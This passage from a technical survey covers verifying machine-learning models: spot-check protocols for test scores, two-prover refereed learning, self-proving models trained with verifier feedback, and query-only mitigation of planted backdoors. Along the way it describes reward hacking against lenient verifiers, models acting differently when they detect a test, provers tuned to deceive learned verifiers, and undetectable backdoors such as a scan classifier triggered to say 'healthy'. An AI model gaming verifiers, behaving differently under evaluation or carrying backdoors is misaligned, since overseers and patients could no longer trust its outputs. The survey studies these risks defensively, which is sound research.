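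The seller's work can also serve many hospitals at once. The parties fix the model, the generator and the evaluation rules, and then a public lottery draw determines the strings. The seller evaluates the model once, and each hospital makes its own spot checks. For k evaluation rules, the number of scans needs to grow only with log k. Each hospital must still keep its spot checks secret until the seller has committed to its answers.

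The result holds only for generated scans. If the total variation distance between the generated and real scans is at most τ, the model's scores on them differ by at most τ, but the protocol provides no bound on τ. The difference can be larger for small groups. Suppose τ is 0.02 and a group makes up 10% of the generated patients. Under Couteau and colleagues' bound, the model's error rate for this group could be off by as much as 50 percentage points.

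Real scans raise a privacy problem, because the hospital has to send them to the seller. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) begins the study of proofs that keep the verifier's sample private when the claim is about a distribution, but an efficient method for test scores would have to be developed separately.

### Evaluators who disagree

Like query delegation, the spot checks assume that both parties would judge any given output the same way. Suppose instead that the hospital's specialists disagree with the seller's on 1% of outputs, and g = 0.05. With the constants above, the hospital makes 240 spot checks, and an honest seller has only a 9% chance of passing them all without a mismatch.

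Couteau and colleagues describe such disagreement with two numbers. On a fraction ρ of the inputs, the two evaluators' scores may differ by any amount. On the rest, they differ by at most γ. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no judgments γ can be 0, and κ is simply the share of outputs on which the evaluators disagree.

Their protocol tolerates some mismatches. The seller states the total score for the sample, then the totals for its two halves, and only then learns which half the hospital will examine. They keep halving the chosen part in the same way until one scan is left, and the hospital compares the seller's score for that scan with its own. For scores between 0 and 1, the hospital records a mismatch with a probability equal to the difference between the two scores. After repeating the whole procedure many times, the hospital accepts if the rate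 of mismatches is at most g/2.

With g = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, an honest seller causes mismatches at a rate of about 1% or less. A false claim causes them at a rate of about 4% or more. That is g − κ instead of g, because the disagreement may happen to bring the hospital's own average closer to the false claim. The hospital can therefore work only with the difference between the two rates, which is

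g − 2κ = 0.03.

Ignoring constant factors, the seller's number of evaluations increases from 1/g² = 400 to 1/(g − 2κ)² ≈ 1,100, and the hospital's from 1/g = 20 to g/(g − 2κ)² ≈ 56.

The usable gap shrinks to zero when κ reaches 2.5%. For yes-or-no judgments, no protocol works if g is smaller than 2κ, however many evaluations the parties make. The hospital cannot consult the seller's specialists, whose average may be κ above or κ below that of its own. It cannot tell these two cases apart, and they differ by 2κ. If specialists disagree on 5% of outputs, for example, the tolerance gap must be at least ten percentage points.

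This limit is serious for judgments about safety or ethics, where people often disagree. The hospital also has to know a bound on κ in advance, because the protocol does not measure κ. And the protocol verifies the score as judged by the seller's evaluators.

### Harmlessness, fairness and calibration

Many other claims about a model can be written as the average of a yes-or-no rule. To verify that at most 2% of outputs are harmful, the parties use a rule that gives 1 for each harmful output and 0 otherwise. Ratings on a scale also work if the parties check whether each rating reaches a random threshold.

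Fairness criteria usually compare rates in two groups, and each rate is a ratio of two averages. For example, the rate of positive predictions among women is the share of patients who are women with a positive prediction, divided by the share who are women. The averages that Couteau and colleagues use for the main criteria are as follows:

| Claim | What the parties compare | Number of averages |
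|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers with the claimed share | 1 |
| Harmlessness | Share of harmful outputs with the claimed share | 1 |
| Statistical parity | Rates of positive predictions in two groups | 4 |
| Equalized odds | The same rates, separately for truly positive and truly negative cases | 8 |
| Calibration at a score of 0.7 | Share of cases with this score that are truly positive, with 70% | 2 |
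| Average-case robustness | Share of inputs for which a random small change alters the prediction, with the claimed share | 1 |

Verifying a claim about a small group takes more evaluations than verifying one about the whole population. If a group makes up 10% of patients, an error of half a percentage point in a population average becomes an error of five points in the group's rate. To verify the group's rate to within five points, the parties therefore need g = 0.005 instead of 0.05. Ignoring constant factors, the seller then needs 40,000 evaluations instead of 400, and the hospital needs 200 instead of 20, unless they can sample patients directly from the group.

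The harmlessness result is an average over the chosen inputs, so rare failures may barely affect it. The result also may not hold outside testing if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Two competing provers

With one prover, the hospital needs about 1/g evaluations of its own. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first posted in October 2025) reduces this to one by using two provers. The verifier has to decide which of two models has the lower loss, and it knows that at least one prover is honest but not which.

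In a simple version, the hospital sends the same scans to both provers and asks for the correct labels and the two models' outputs. If the provers agree on everything, all the answers are right, since one prover is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the hospital checks one disputed value, finds out which prover lied, and uses the other's answers. But if both provers tell the same lie, the hospital won't detect it. Canetti and colleagues expect that the guarantees will often still hold if both provers are strategic but have opposing goals. Debate between AI systems is based on the same idea.

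The main result compares two very accurate models. Suppose one is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two in a million. Random testing would take millions of inputs to show the difference, so the protocol looks only at inputs on which the models disagree. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one model is right on each of these. If one model's loss is more than 1.1 times the other's, it is wrong on more than 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, of the disagreements. Ignoring constants, detecting this takes about 100 random disagreements, and detecting a factor of 1 + ε takes about 1/ε².

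The verifier could search for a long time before finding any disagreements, so it asks the provers for them. The provers report the total number of disagreements and which ones appear at randomly chosen positions in an ordered list. If their totals differ, the verifier can ask for the totals in each half of the domain and continue with a half on which the provers differ. For inputs of d bits, d steps lead to a single disputed input.

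For uniformly distributed inputs, the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, except with a small constant probability. The verifier queries the ground truth once and exchanges (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(d) bits with the provers. For other distributions and more general measures of loss, the factor is 3 + ε. With a single prover, the verifier would need to query the ground truth on almost every possible input to achieve comparable precision.

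But the provers may have to go through all 2^d inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove, without any assumption, that a general protocol requires exponential work if the provers can only query the models. If the provers can inspect the models, the lower bound relies on the assumption that problems such as 3SAT, which asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple conditions, take exponential time. A fast protocol would also solve these problems quickly.

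The verifier must also know the input distribution. This is realistic in the main example, where a researcher chooses a distribution of proteins and compares two models that predict how the proteins interact. Each check of the truth takes laboratory work, so it is valuable to need only one. A hospital knows its patients only through samples, so an additive error of η requires at least on the order of 1/η samples. Ignoring constants, a protocol that allows both kinds of error, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, uses about 101,000 unlabelled scans. The provers determine the correct labels for about 100 of them, and the hospital makes one check.

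### Proofs that a computation was run

Statistical protocols for test scores assume that the hospital can run the model and that the seller does not change it during the test. Cryptographic proofs of computation can remove both assumptions. The seller publishes a short digest of the model's weights and, for each answer, proves that the model with this digest produced that answer from the given scan. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing else about the weights, so the seller can keep them secret. These systems are usually argument systems because they rely on the digest.

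A proof of inference establishes that y = M(x) for a particular input x, and a proof of training covers the run of the training program. Neither shows how well the model performs on a population. A seller could pick 10,000 easy scans and give a valid proof of the model's score on them. Couteau and colleagues point out that sellers can also influence results through the training data, the choice of metric and the settings of the training program. In their protocols, either the hospital or a public lottery draws the scans.

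The two approaches also require very different amounts of computation. In the statistical protocol, an honest seller does little more than run the test it would have to run anyway. A cryptographic prover has to turn every arithmetic operation inside the model into an equation and prove that all the equations hold, which takes far longer than running the model. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs of training were further from practical use. Kaizen, also from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Newer systems are probably faster, but models have also grown.

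Spot checks could greatly reduce the time needed for proofs of inference. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 answers one after another would take 104 days, while proving 100 would take 25 hours. A seller could publish the digest of its weights before the hospital draws the scans, commit to all 10,000 answers, and then prove only the 100 or so that the hospital selects.

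## Models trained to prove each answer, 2024–2026

Even a verified test score is an average, so it does not show whether a particular answer is right. If a chatbot scores 90% on algebra tests, a student who asks it an algebra question still cannot tell whether the answer is one of the 10% it gets wrong. The errors may all fall on one type of question, and the student's question may be of that type. Asking for an explanation helps little, because a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

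In May 2024, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues posted *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, which proposed training a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verifier. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The claim to be proved is that y is the correct answer to x, and the model and the verifier both know x and y, as in the original interactive proofs. PAC verification instead concerns a rule's average loss on an unknown population.

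### The definition

Let F\* be the function that gives the correct answer to every input. The model states an answer y, the verifier V asks a fixed number of questions, the model replies to each, and V accepts or rejects. A person writes V and proves that it is complete and sound on every input. Completeness is perfect, meaning that an honest prover can make V accept the correct answer with probability 1. Soundness means that no prover, even one that knows V's code, can make V accept a wrong answer with probability above s. This must hold without a hardness assumption, so a verifier from an argument system would not qualify.

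Unlike those two properties, *verifiability* describes the model. It is the probability that V accepts the model's answer when the input is drawn from a given distribution μ. A *β-self-proving* model has a verifiability of at least β. Verifiability is an average over μ because a trained network will not match the honest prover on every input. The model may therefore fail to prove its answer on some inputs, but the protection against wrong answers holds on all of them.

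A high acceptance rate also implies high accuracy. V accepts either a correct answer, with probability at most equal to the model's accuracy, or a wrong one, with probability at most s. So β ≤ accuracy + s, which gives

accuracy ≥ β − s.

If V accepts 96% of a model's answers and s is 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. V's verdicts on fresh inputs are enough to estimate β without knowing the correct answers.

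However, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much larger than s, which limits only the share of wrong answers that V accepts. If a model gets only 100 of 10,000 questions right and s is 1%, V may accept about 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so almost half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the proof with fresh coins makes s small enough to avoid this problem. A small s also matters when a user keeps asking until V accepts, because k attempts can raise the risk of accepting a wrong answer to k·s.

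### A proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues test the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 212 and 159, it is 53. To prove this, the model sends two whole numbers as coefficients, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
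- The coefficients give the claimed answer, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The division check shows that 53 is a common divisor of 212 and 159. The subtraction shows that none is larger, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53.

The verifier needs both checks. The false answer 1 divides both numbers, but no coefficients produce it, because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. A prover could send the coefficients 2 and −2 for the false answer 106, since 424 − 318 = 106, but 106 does not divide 159. No false answer can pass both checks, so s = 0.

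The proof is a single message, like the certificates that define NP. Checking it takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Finding the coefficients takes more work. For 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and gets the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, so the greatest common divisor is 1. Tracking how each remainder arose gives the coefficients −11 and 13, which satisfy −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = −506 + 507 = 1.

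### Transcript learning

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which may be a piece of a word or, in this case, a digit or a sign. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate successful proofs:

1. Draw an input and obtain an accepted transcript for it, for example by running an honest prover with the verifier. The transcript contains the answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies.
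2. For each token the prover wrote, compute the probability α that the model would have written the same token after the same beginning. Skip the verifier's tokens, which the model does not have to produce.
3. For each of these tokens, compute the gradient d of log α. This is the direction in which a change to the model's weights θ raises log α fastest.
4. Change the weights by λ × (the product of all the α) × (the sum of all the d), where λ is a small step size.
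5. Repeat with new inputs, and finally output the average of the weights over all steps.

The product of the α values is the probability that the model reproduces the prover's whole side of the transcript. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives the formula in step 4. Each step therefore increases, on average, the *agreement* A(θ), the probability that the model reproduces an accepted transcript for a random input.

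Agreement is never higher than verifiability, because the verifier accepts every transcript that the model reproduces. It can be lower, because a claim may have several proofs. For example, the coefficients 4 and −5 are also valid for 212 and 159 (848 − 795 = 53), but they count as a failure to agree if the transcript has 1 and −1.

If the proof system is doubly efficient, whoever trains the model can run the honest prover to collect transcripts. Otherwise, they may be able to choose the proof first and then construct a matching input. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but one can multiply known primes, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how they were constructed and do worse on other inputs.

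### The convergence theorem and its concavity assumption

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning works under three conditions:

- A(θ) is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below the straight line between two of its points.
- Some weights θ\* of length less than B achieve an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The gradient of a token's log-probability never has length greater than L.

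If the transcript has at most C tokens, the expected verifiability after

N ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε²

steps is at least 1 − ε. The proof applies a standard result on gradient ascent. For a concave function, the averaged weights do worse than θ\* by at most CBL/√N, which is ε/2 for this N. Doubling the length of the proof quadruples the number of transcripts in the bound.

The concavity assumption is very strong. A concave function on the whole space of weights is either constant or falls without limit in some direction, and a probability cannot fall below 0. So the assumption, taken literally, holds only if no change to the weights affects the agreement. The argument would still work if A were concave only in a region that contains θ\* and the path of training, but this weaker assumption fails even for very simple models.

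A is not concave in the following example. A model with a single weight θ writes transcripts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 210, and it writes each correct token with probability e^θ/(e^θ + 209). At θ = 0 it guesses at random, and at θ = 11 it reproduces about 97% of transcripts. If A were concave, the model would reproduce at least 48% of them at the halfway point, θ = 5.5, but it reproduces about 0.2%.

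Amit and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold for deep networks in general and offer the theorem as a way to build intuition. It cannot predict whether training a real network will succeed, but soundness does not depend on the theorem. If training goes badly, the verifier accepts few of the model's answers but still rejects the wrong ones.

### Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback

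The other training method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF), does not need any honest transcripts:

1. Draw an input and let the model answer it.
2. Run the verifier's code to produce its questions, and let the model reply to them.
3. If the verifier accepts, change the weights by λ × (the sum of all the d), which makes the model more likely to produce this transcript again. If it rejects, leave the weights as they are.

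This method needs only inputs and the verifier's code, not correct answers. On average, each training step follows the gradient of verifiability itself, so any valid proof counts as a success, including 4 and −5.

But under RLVF, a model learns nothing until it produces a proof that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts one transcript in a million, almost all the computation is wasted. Amit and colleagues therefore train the model with transcript learning first, then improve it with RLVF. They do not prove that RLVF converges. It is a *policy gradient* method of reinforcement learning, and the convergence of these methods is still an active area of research.

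### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters from scratch. The inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000, written in base 210 and drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
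| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model correctly answered 988 of 1,000 pairs but proved only 603 of its answers. Most of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

*Annotations* are intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, inserted between the answer and the coefficients. The model generates and uses these steps, but the verifier receives only the coefficients, so soundness is unaffected. The answer comes first, so it is fixed before the model works out a proof.

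Amit and colleagues varied the number of annotated steps, and the annotated models always proved more answers than they could have by simply carrying out Euclid's algorithm in writing. That method would prove an answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within the annotated number of steps.

RLVF was far slower, taking four million steps and more than a month on a single graphics processor, while the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each. The size of RLVF's benefit is unclear because the paper reports it inconsistently. The table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, but the text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives 48% as the starting point.

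The annotated model makes 14 errors per 1,000 pairs, compared with 2 for the model trained on answers only. The verifier rejects all 14, so a user who discards unproved answers gets no wrong ones but has no answer for 40 of the 1,000 pairs. The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, though only on a problem that Euclid's algorithm already solves quickly and without error.

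### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues introduced *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for the language model Tülu 3. A program checks each response, and training reinforces the responses it accepts. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

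RLVR usually uses the same training method but doesn't require the model to prove its answers. For a school mathematics problem, the checking program typically compares the model's final number with a stored solution. A user with a new question has no stored solution, so the trained model's answers come without any guarantee. Orr Paradise, one of the inventors of RLVF, said in a lecture at MIT that the verifiers used so far "have rarely been provably sound" (Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*).

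A model trained with an unsound verifier can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, a form of *reward hacking*. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward rises while correctness falls. They also showed that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect the accepted errors. For example, if a verifier accepts both 7 and 9, training looks the same whichever is correct. They propose checking some responses independently and using the results to correct the training.

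*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes experiments with verifiers that accept certain wrong answers as well as the correct one. At a fixed rate of false acceptances, the amount of reward hacking depends on how many questions share the same wrong answer, and sharing can either suppress or amplify it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares exact rewards with deliberately degraded ones. Training with one overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every repetition.

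### Verifiers that are themselves trained

Many tasks have no hand-written verifier, so researchers have tried to train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, against each other. They rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for every "yes" verdict, correct or not.

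The result depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies:

- If the verifier has to commit to a strategy before it sees the problem and the prover then responds, the equilibria of the game are exactly the sound and complete proof systems. This assumes that the verifier's network can represent such a system.
- If the prover commits first, it does best to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier could use any information to expose false claims.
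- If both commit at once, every sound and complete proof system is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

In practice, training only approximates an equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues tested soundness by attacking the verifier. In one task, the verifier had access to only part of an image, and the prover sent it a location to check for a blue plus sign. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to deceive it. Its precision under this attack was 0.99, compared with 0 for a verifier trained with a cooperative prover. They note that it may still accept false proofs that are hard to find, so the test shows resistance to the attacks they tried rather than soundness against every prover.

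Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that equilibria may not correspond to valid proofs once certain restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. They proposed stronger protocols with several rounds, in which the verifier learns from labelled examples. If training minimises the verifier's average error, a prover may still be able to deceive it reliably on rare inputs. Minimising the worst-case error would be safer, but during training this error can be measured only on the available examples.

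Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how much data a verifier needs to learn to check step-by-step solutions written in ordinary language. They assume that a finite class H of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one. The table gives their bounds for a million candidates, with all error parameters at 1% and constant factors ignored.

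| Training data | Guarantee for the learned verifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Wrong on at most 1% of solutions from the same source | 1,800 |
| Random problems with all their correct solutions, if these are few | On 99% of problems, accepts every correct solution and no faulty one | 1,800 |
| Random problems with one correct solution each | Never accepts a faulty solution, and accepts most correct ones on most problems | 10 billion |

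The guarantee in the top row can easily stop applying in practice. When the verifier rejects a step, a language model will naturally try others until one is accepted. These revised solutions don't come from the same source as the training data, so the 1% bound doesn't cover them. The guarantee in the middle row covers every solution to a problem, but it can still fail completely on 1% of problems.

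The verifier in the bottom row accepts a solution only if every candidate in H consistent with the training data accepts it. A perfect verifier in H is always among these candidates, so the method never accepts a faulty solution on any problem. This recovers full soundness but requires H to contain a perfect verifier, which is hard to establish for arguments in ordinary language. The method also needs far more data, since the number of examples grows with the size of H instead of its logarithm.

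*Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a verifier that continues to learn while in use, and distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it places the first faulty step too late, and a completeness mistake if it places it too early. An off-the-shelf language model used as a verifier without further training is not guaranteed to be sound or complete, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests only whether its verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

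Learning to convince a verifier can also reduce a model's accuracy, as it did slightly in the divisor experiment. For games with learned verifiers, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answers.

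### Someone has to write the verifier

A self-proving model offers full soundness only because someone has written a verifier for the task and proved it sound. Such a verifier exists for every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. But the theorem applies only to problems with a precise mathematical definition, which many practical questions lack. For example, whether a scan shows a disease depends on the patient's body, so a biopsy might settle the question, but no known calculation on the image can prove the diagnosis.

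Each task also needs its own verifier and, with the methods of Amit and colleagues, its own model. Paradise asks, as an open problem, whether one model could learn to prove its answers to a whole class of verifiers. General-purpose language models can already do this to some extent. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks from 15 types of problem. In each task, the agent had to prove a true claim to a verifier whose soundness error is at most 2⁻²³.

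The agent convinced the verifier in 62 tasks on average with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 41 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On the 40 tasks that required randomised proofs with several rounds, Sol succeeded in 21 and Terra in 9. In eight of these 40 tasks, Sol found the right method but failed, for example because it followed the protocol incorrectly.

Proof assistants such as Lean reduce the number of verifiers needed, because one program can check proofs of any statement written in its formal language. But the user's question must first be translated into that language, and the program cannot check whether the translation is faithful, so it may accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from the question.

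AI models can also write verifiers. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate verifier for each theorem. One of the researchers then examined 177 outputs of the model trained with these verifiers, including 101 that the verifiers had accepted, and traced no error to a faulty verifier. If the 101 outputs are a random sample, this result is still consistent with faulty verifiers causing errors in up to about 3% of accepted outputs. Soundness would have to cover every possible output, including any that further training might teach the model to find, but the audit covered only outputs the model had produced.

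## Removing planted flaws without detecting them, 2022–2026

A self-proving model protects its user on every input, but it needs a sound verifier for the task, and nobody has one for medical scans. The hospital therefore still depends on guarantees about averages. A model can meet these guarantees and still contain a *backdoor*, a planted flaw that changes its output on inputs the attacker chooses without changing its average accuracy. For example, a seller could deliver a classifier that is right on 90% of scans but reports "healthy" whenever a scan contains a certain faint pattern. If almost no ordinary scan contains the pattern, neither a verified test score nor PAC verification rules out such a flaw.

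Inspecting the model may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors. In response, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, looked for ways to remove backdoors without finding them first. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. *Mitigation* in this sense means wrapping or rebuilding a model so that any backdoor loses its effect.

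### Self-correction

The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. On 15% of inputs, scattered at random, it gives an arbitrary wrong answer. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calls the program three times:

1. The program computes x + u.
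2. It computes y − u.
3. It adds the two results, and u cancels out.

With n = 100, x = 47, y = 85 and u = 30, the results are 77, 55 and 32, and 32 is the correct remainder when 132 is divided by 100. All three calls are right with probability about 0.85³, or 61%, so a single run errs about 39% of the time. Since this is less than half, the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the majority answer. For large n, about 530 runs bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million.

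The user never learns which sums the program gets wrong. However, this version works only because the errors are scattered. If the program failed on every sum whose first number is 47, step 1 would go wrong every time, even though only 1% of inputs would be affected for n = 100. An attacker can concentrate errors in this way. A defence against backdoors therefore needs each call, taken alone, to look like a random draw from the whole population. To spoil many of the calls, the attacker would then have to make the model noticeably less accurate.

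### What counts as a clean model

Even an honest seller has no model that is right on every scan, so the hospital cannot demand one. Goldwasser and colleagues instead call a mitigator secure if it produces essentially the same clean model whichever model with loss at most some ε₀ the seller picked. Many models meet this bound, and a backdoor, in their broad definition, is any procedure that maliciously picks one of them.

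More exactly, each population in some family must have a fixed distribution of clean models, which the defender defines without reference to the supplied model. Whenever the supplied model has a loss of at most ε₀, the mitigator's output must meet two conditions:

- *Security.* The distribution of the output is within a negligible total variation distance of the fixed distribution.
- *Accuracy.* The output has a loss of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

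The clean model may still misread scans, but the seller has practically no influence on which ones. For models that predict numbers, a weaker form of security requires only that each prediction be within δ of the clean model's, except with negligible probability.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish a *global* mitigator, which outputs an entire clean model, from a *local* mitigator, which receives one input and outputs only the clean model's answer to it. Local mitigation can take far less work. Either kind must use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the hospital could discard the supplied model and train its own.

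Both kinds only query the supplied model, so they work without access to its weights. They are secure without a hardness assumption, even against a seller with unlimited computing power, provided two conditions hold. The supplied model must be accurate enough, which the hospital can test on labelled examples. The population, which the seller does not control, must belong to the family for which the mitigator works, and the hospital usually has to assume that it does.

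### Rebuilding a function from its large coefficients

The global mitigator applies to functions of n yes-or-no findings whose Fourier coefficients are either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Goldwasser and colleagues call such functions *τ-heavy*. All combinations of findings must be equally likely, and the true labels must be close to some τ-heavy function h. The mitigator works as follows:

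1. It runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the supplied model to list the sets with large coefficients. The list includes every coefficient of at least 2τ/3 and none below τ/2.
2. It estimates each listed coefficient from fresh labelled examples, without using the model.
3. It outputs the sum of the listed parities, weighted by these estimates. For yes-or-no labels, it takes the sign of the sum.

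The supplied model affects the output only through the list, and the list is the same for every model the seller could have supplied. If the supplied model and h both have a squared error of at most (τ/6)², each coefficient of the model is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. A coefficient that is at least τ in h is therefore at least 2τ/3 in the model, and one that is zero in h is at most τ/3 in the model. No coefficient of the model falls between these bounds, so step 1 finds exactly the nonzero coefficients of h.

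The method works only if the permitted error is this small. A seller who could add a squared error of τ² could delete a coefficient of size τ, and the list would then depend on which coefficient the seller deleted.

The condition is strict in practice. For yes-or-no labels, the proof allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². A decision tree that asks up to 7 questions about a patient with 128 findings has nonzero coefficients of at least 1/64. With τ = 1/64, the supplied model may be wrong on at most one input in 590,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million test cases without a mistake. The true labels must also fit the tree equally well.

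In return, the mitigator saves much computing time. A standard method for learning such a tree from random examples estimates a coefficient for each of the about 100 billion sets of up to 7 findings. For n findings and trees of depth log₂ n, the mitigator runs in polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the functions that depend on only log₂ n findings from random examples. This conjecture supports the claim that mitigation takes less computation than learning, but the security proof does not need it.

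### Extrapolating along a line

Now suppose the model predicts a number, such as a dose, and the true value is nearly a linear function of n measurements. The measurements are uniformly distributed over a convex region inside a ball. The approach from the addition example can fail here. For a patient x\*, a local mitigator would pick a random point u and add the model's values at u and x\* − u, but x\* − u may lie outside the region. Its distribution also depends on x\*, so an attacker who has chosen x\* can corrupt the points the mitigator is likely to use.

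Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a random point x and then a second point x′ on the line from x\* through x. They choose the distance of x′ so that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly distributed over the region. The mitigator evaluates the supplied model at both points and extends the straight line through the two values back to x\*. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the results, which a minority of corrupted values cannot shift far.

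The distance r from x\* to x′ should have a density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, which puts most points near the boundary. Suppose instead that x′ were chosen uniformly along the line, and that x\* is the centre of a 10-dimensional ball. Half of the points would then lie within half the radius, where only 1/1,024 of the ball's volume is. An attacker could corrupt this inner part with almost no loss of accuracy and spoil half the calls.

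This makes the extrapolation sensitive to errors. If the two points lie at distances of 0.98 and 0.99 from x\*, and the model's values there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the extrapolated value is off by 0.197. In general, errors grow by a factor of order n. The theorem requires that the supplied model and some linear function both be within δ/(20n) of the labels on at least 99% of the population. Every prediction is then within δ of the linear function, except with negligible probability. With n = 100 measurements, the supplied model's error would have to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the hospital will accept in a prediction.

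The number of calls does not depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function takes on the order of n of them. However, the seller can still choose where each prediction falls within the margin of ±δ. A second version removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious. It uses fresh labelled examples to estimate and subtract any offset the seller introduced, then averages the medians of many small batches. Errors grow by a factor of order n^0.9 instead of n, or, ignoring constants, 63 instead of 100 for 100 measurements.

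The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line. The number of calls to the model grows only in proportion to d, while learning such a polynomial takes a number of examples exponential in d. But errors now grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. For n = 100 and d = 4, this factor is more than six trillion, ignoring constants, so the supplied model would need more precision than the common 32-bit numbers provide.

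Growth of this kind is unavoidable if the prediction has to match the true polynomial. For example, on a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. A supplied model that always outputs 0 therefore has a very small average error if this is the true polynomial, and no error if the true polynomial is 0. A mitigator that only queries the model cannot distinguish these two cases, even though the correct predictions at the centre differ by 1.

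### Smoothing and further training

*Randomised smoothing*, an older method, also queries a model many times for one input, using slightly altered copies of the input and combining the answers. This can protect an honestly trained model against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The method assumes that the model is right on most inputs near the original.

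A malicious seller can make the model wrong on an input's entire neighbourhood. In 10 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the domain's radius contains one ten-billionth of the domain's volume, so the corruption does not noticeably affect average accuracy. Mitigators based on self-correction avoid this problem because they spread their calls to the model over the whole population.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues examined a form of smoothing that can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows how much a triggered input may differ from the original. But a seller who knows how much noise the client will add can design the backdoor to use a larger change to the input, and adding enough noise to cover every change may make the model useless. They also found that a backdoor may survive a few further training steps.

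The third defence they considered, a proof of correct training, has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the program and the data. It also assumes that the client has specified the training program, so it would not protect a hospital that relies on a seller's expertise to design the training.

### Why the data need structure

Being able to query the supplied model gives a mitigator one advantage over someone who trains a new model from random examples. For arbitrary populations, this advantage is small. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that a learner can turn any algorithm that uses queries and works for all distributions into one that uses only random examples. The learner draws about d·log(d/ε)/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension, and runs the query algorithm as if these examples were the whole population, using them to answer its queries. Any other input has zero probability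 in this small population, so the learner can answer queries about it arbitrarily.

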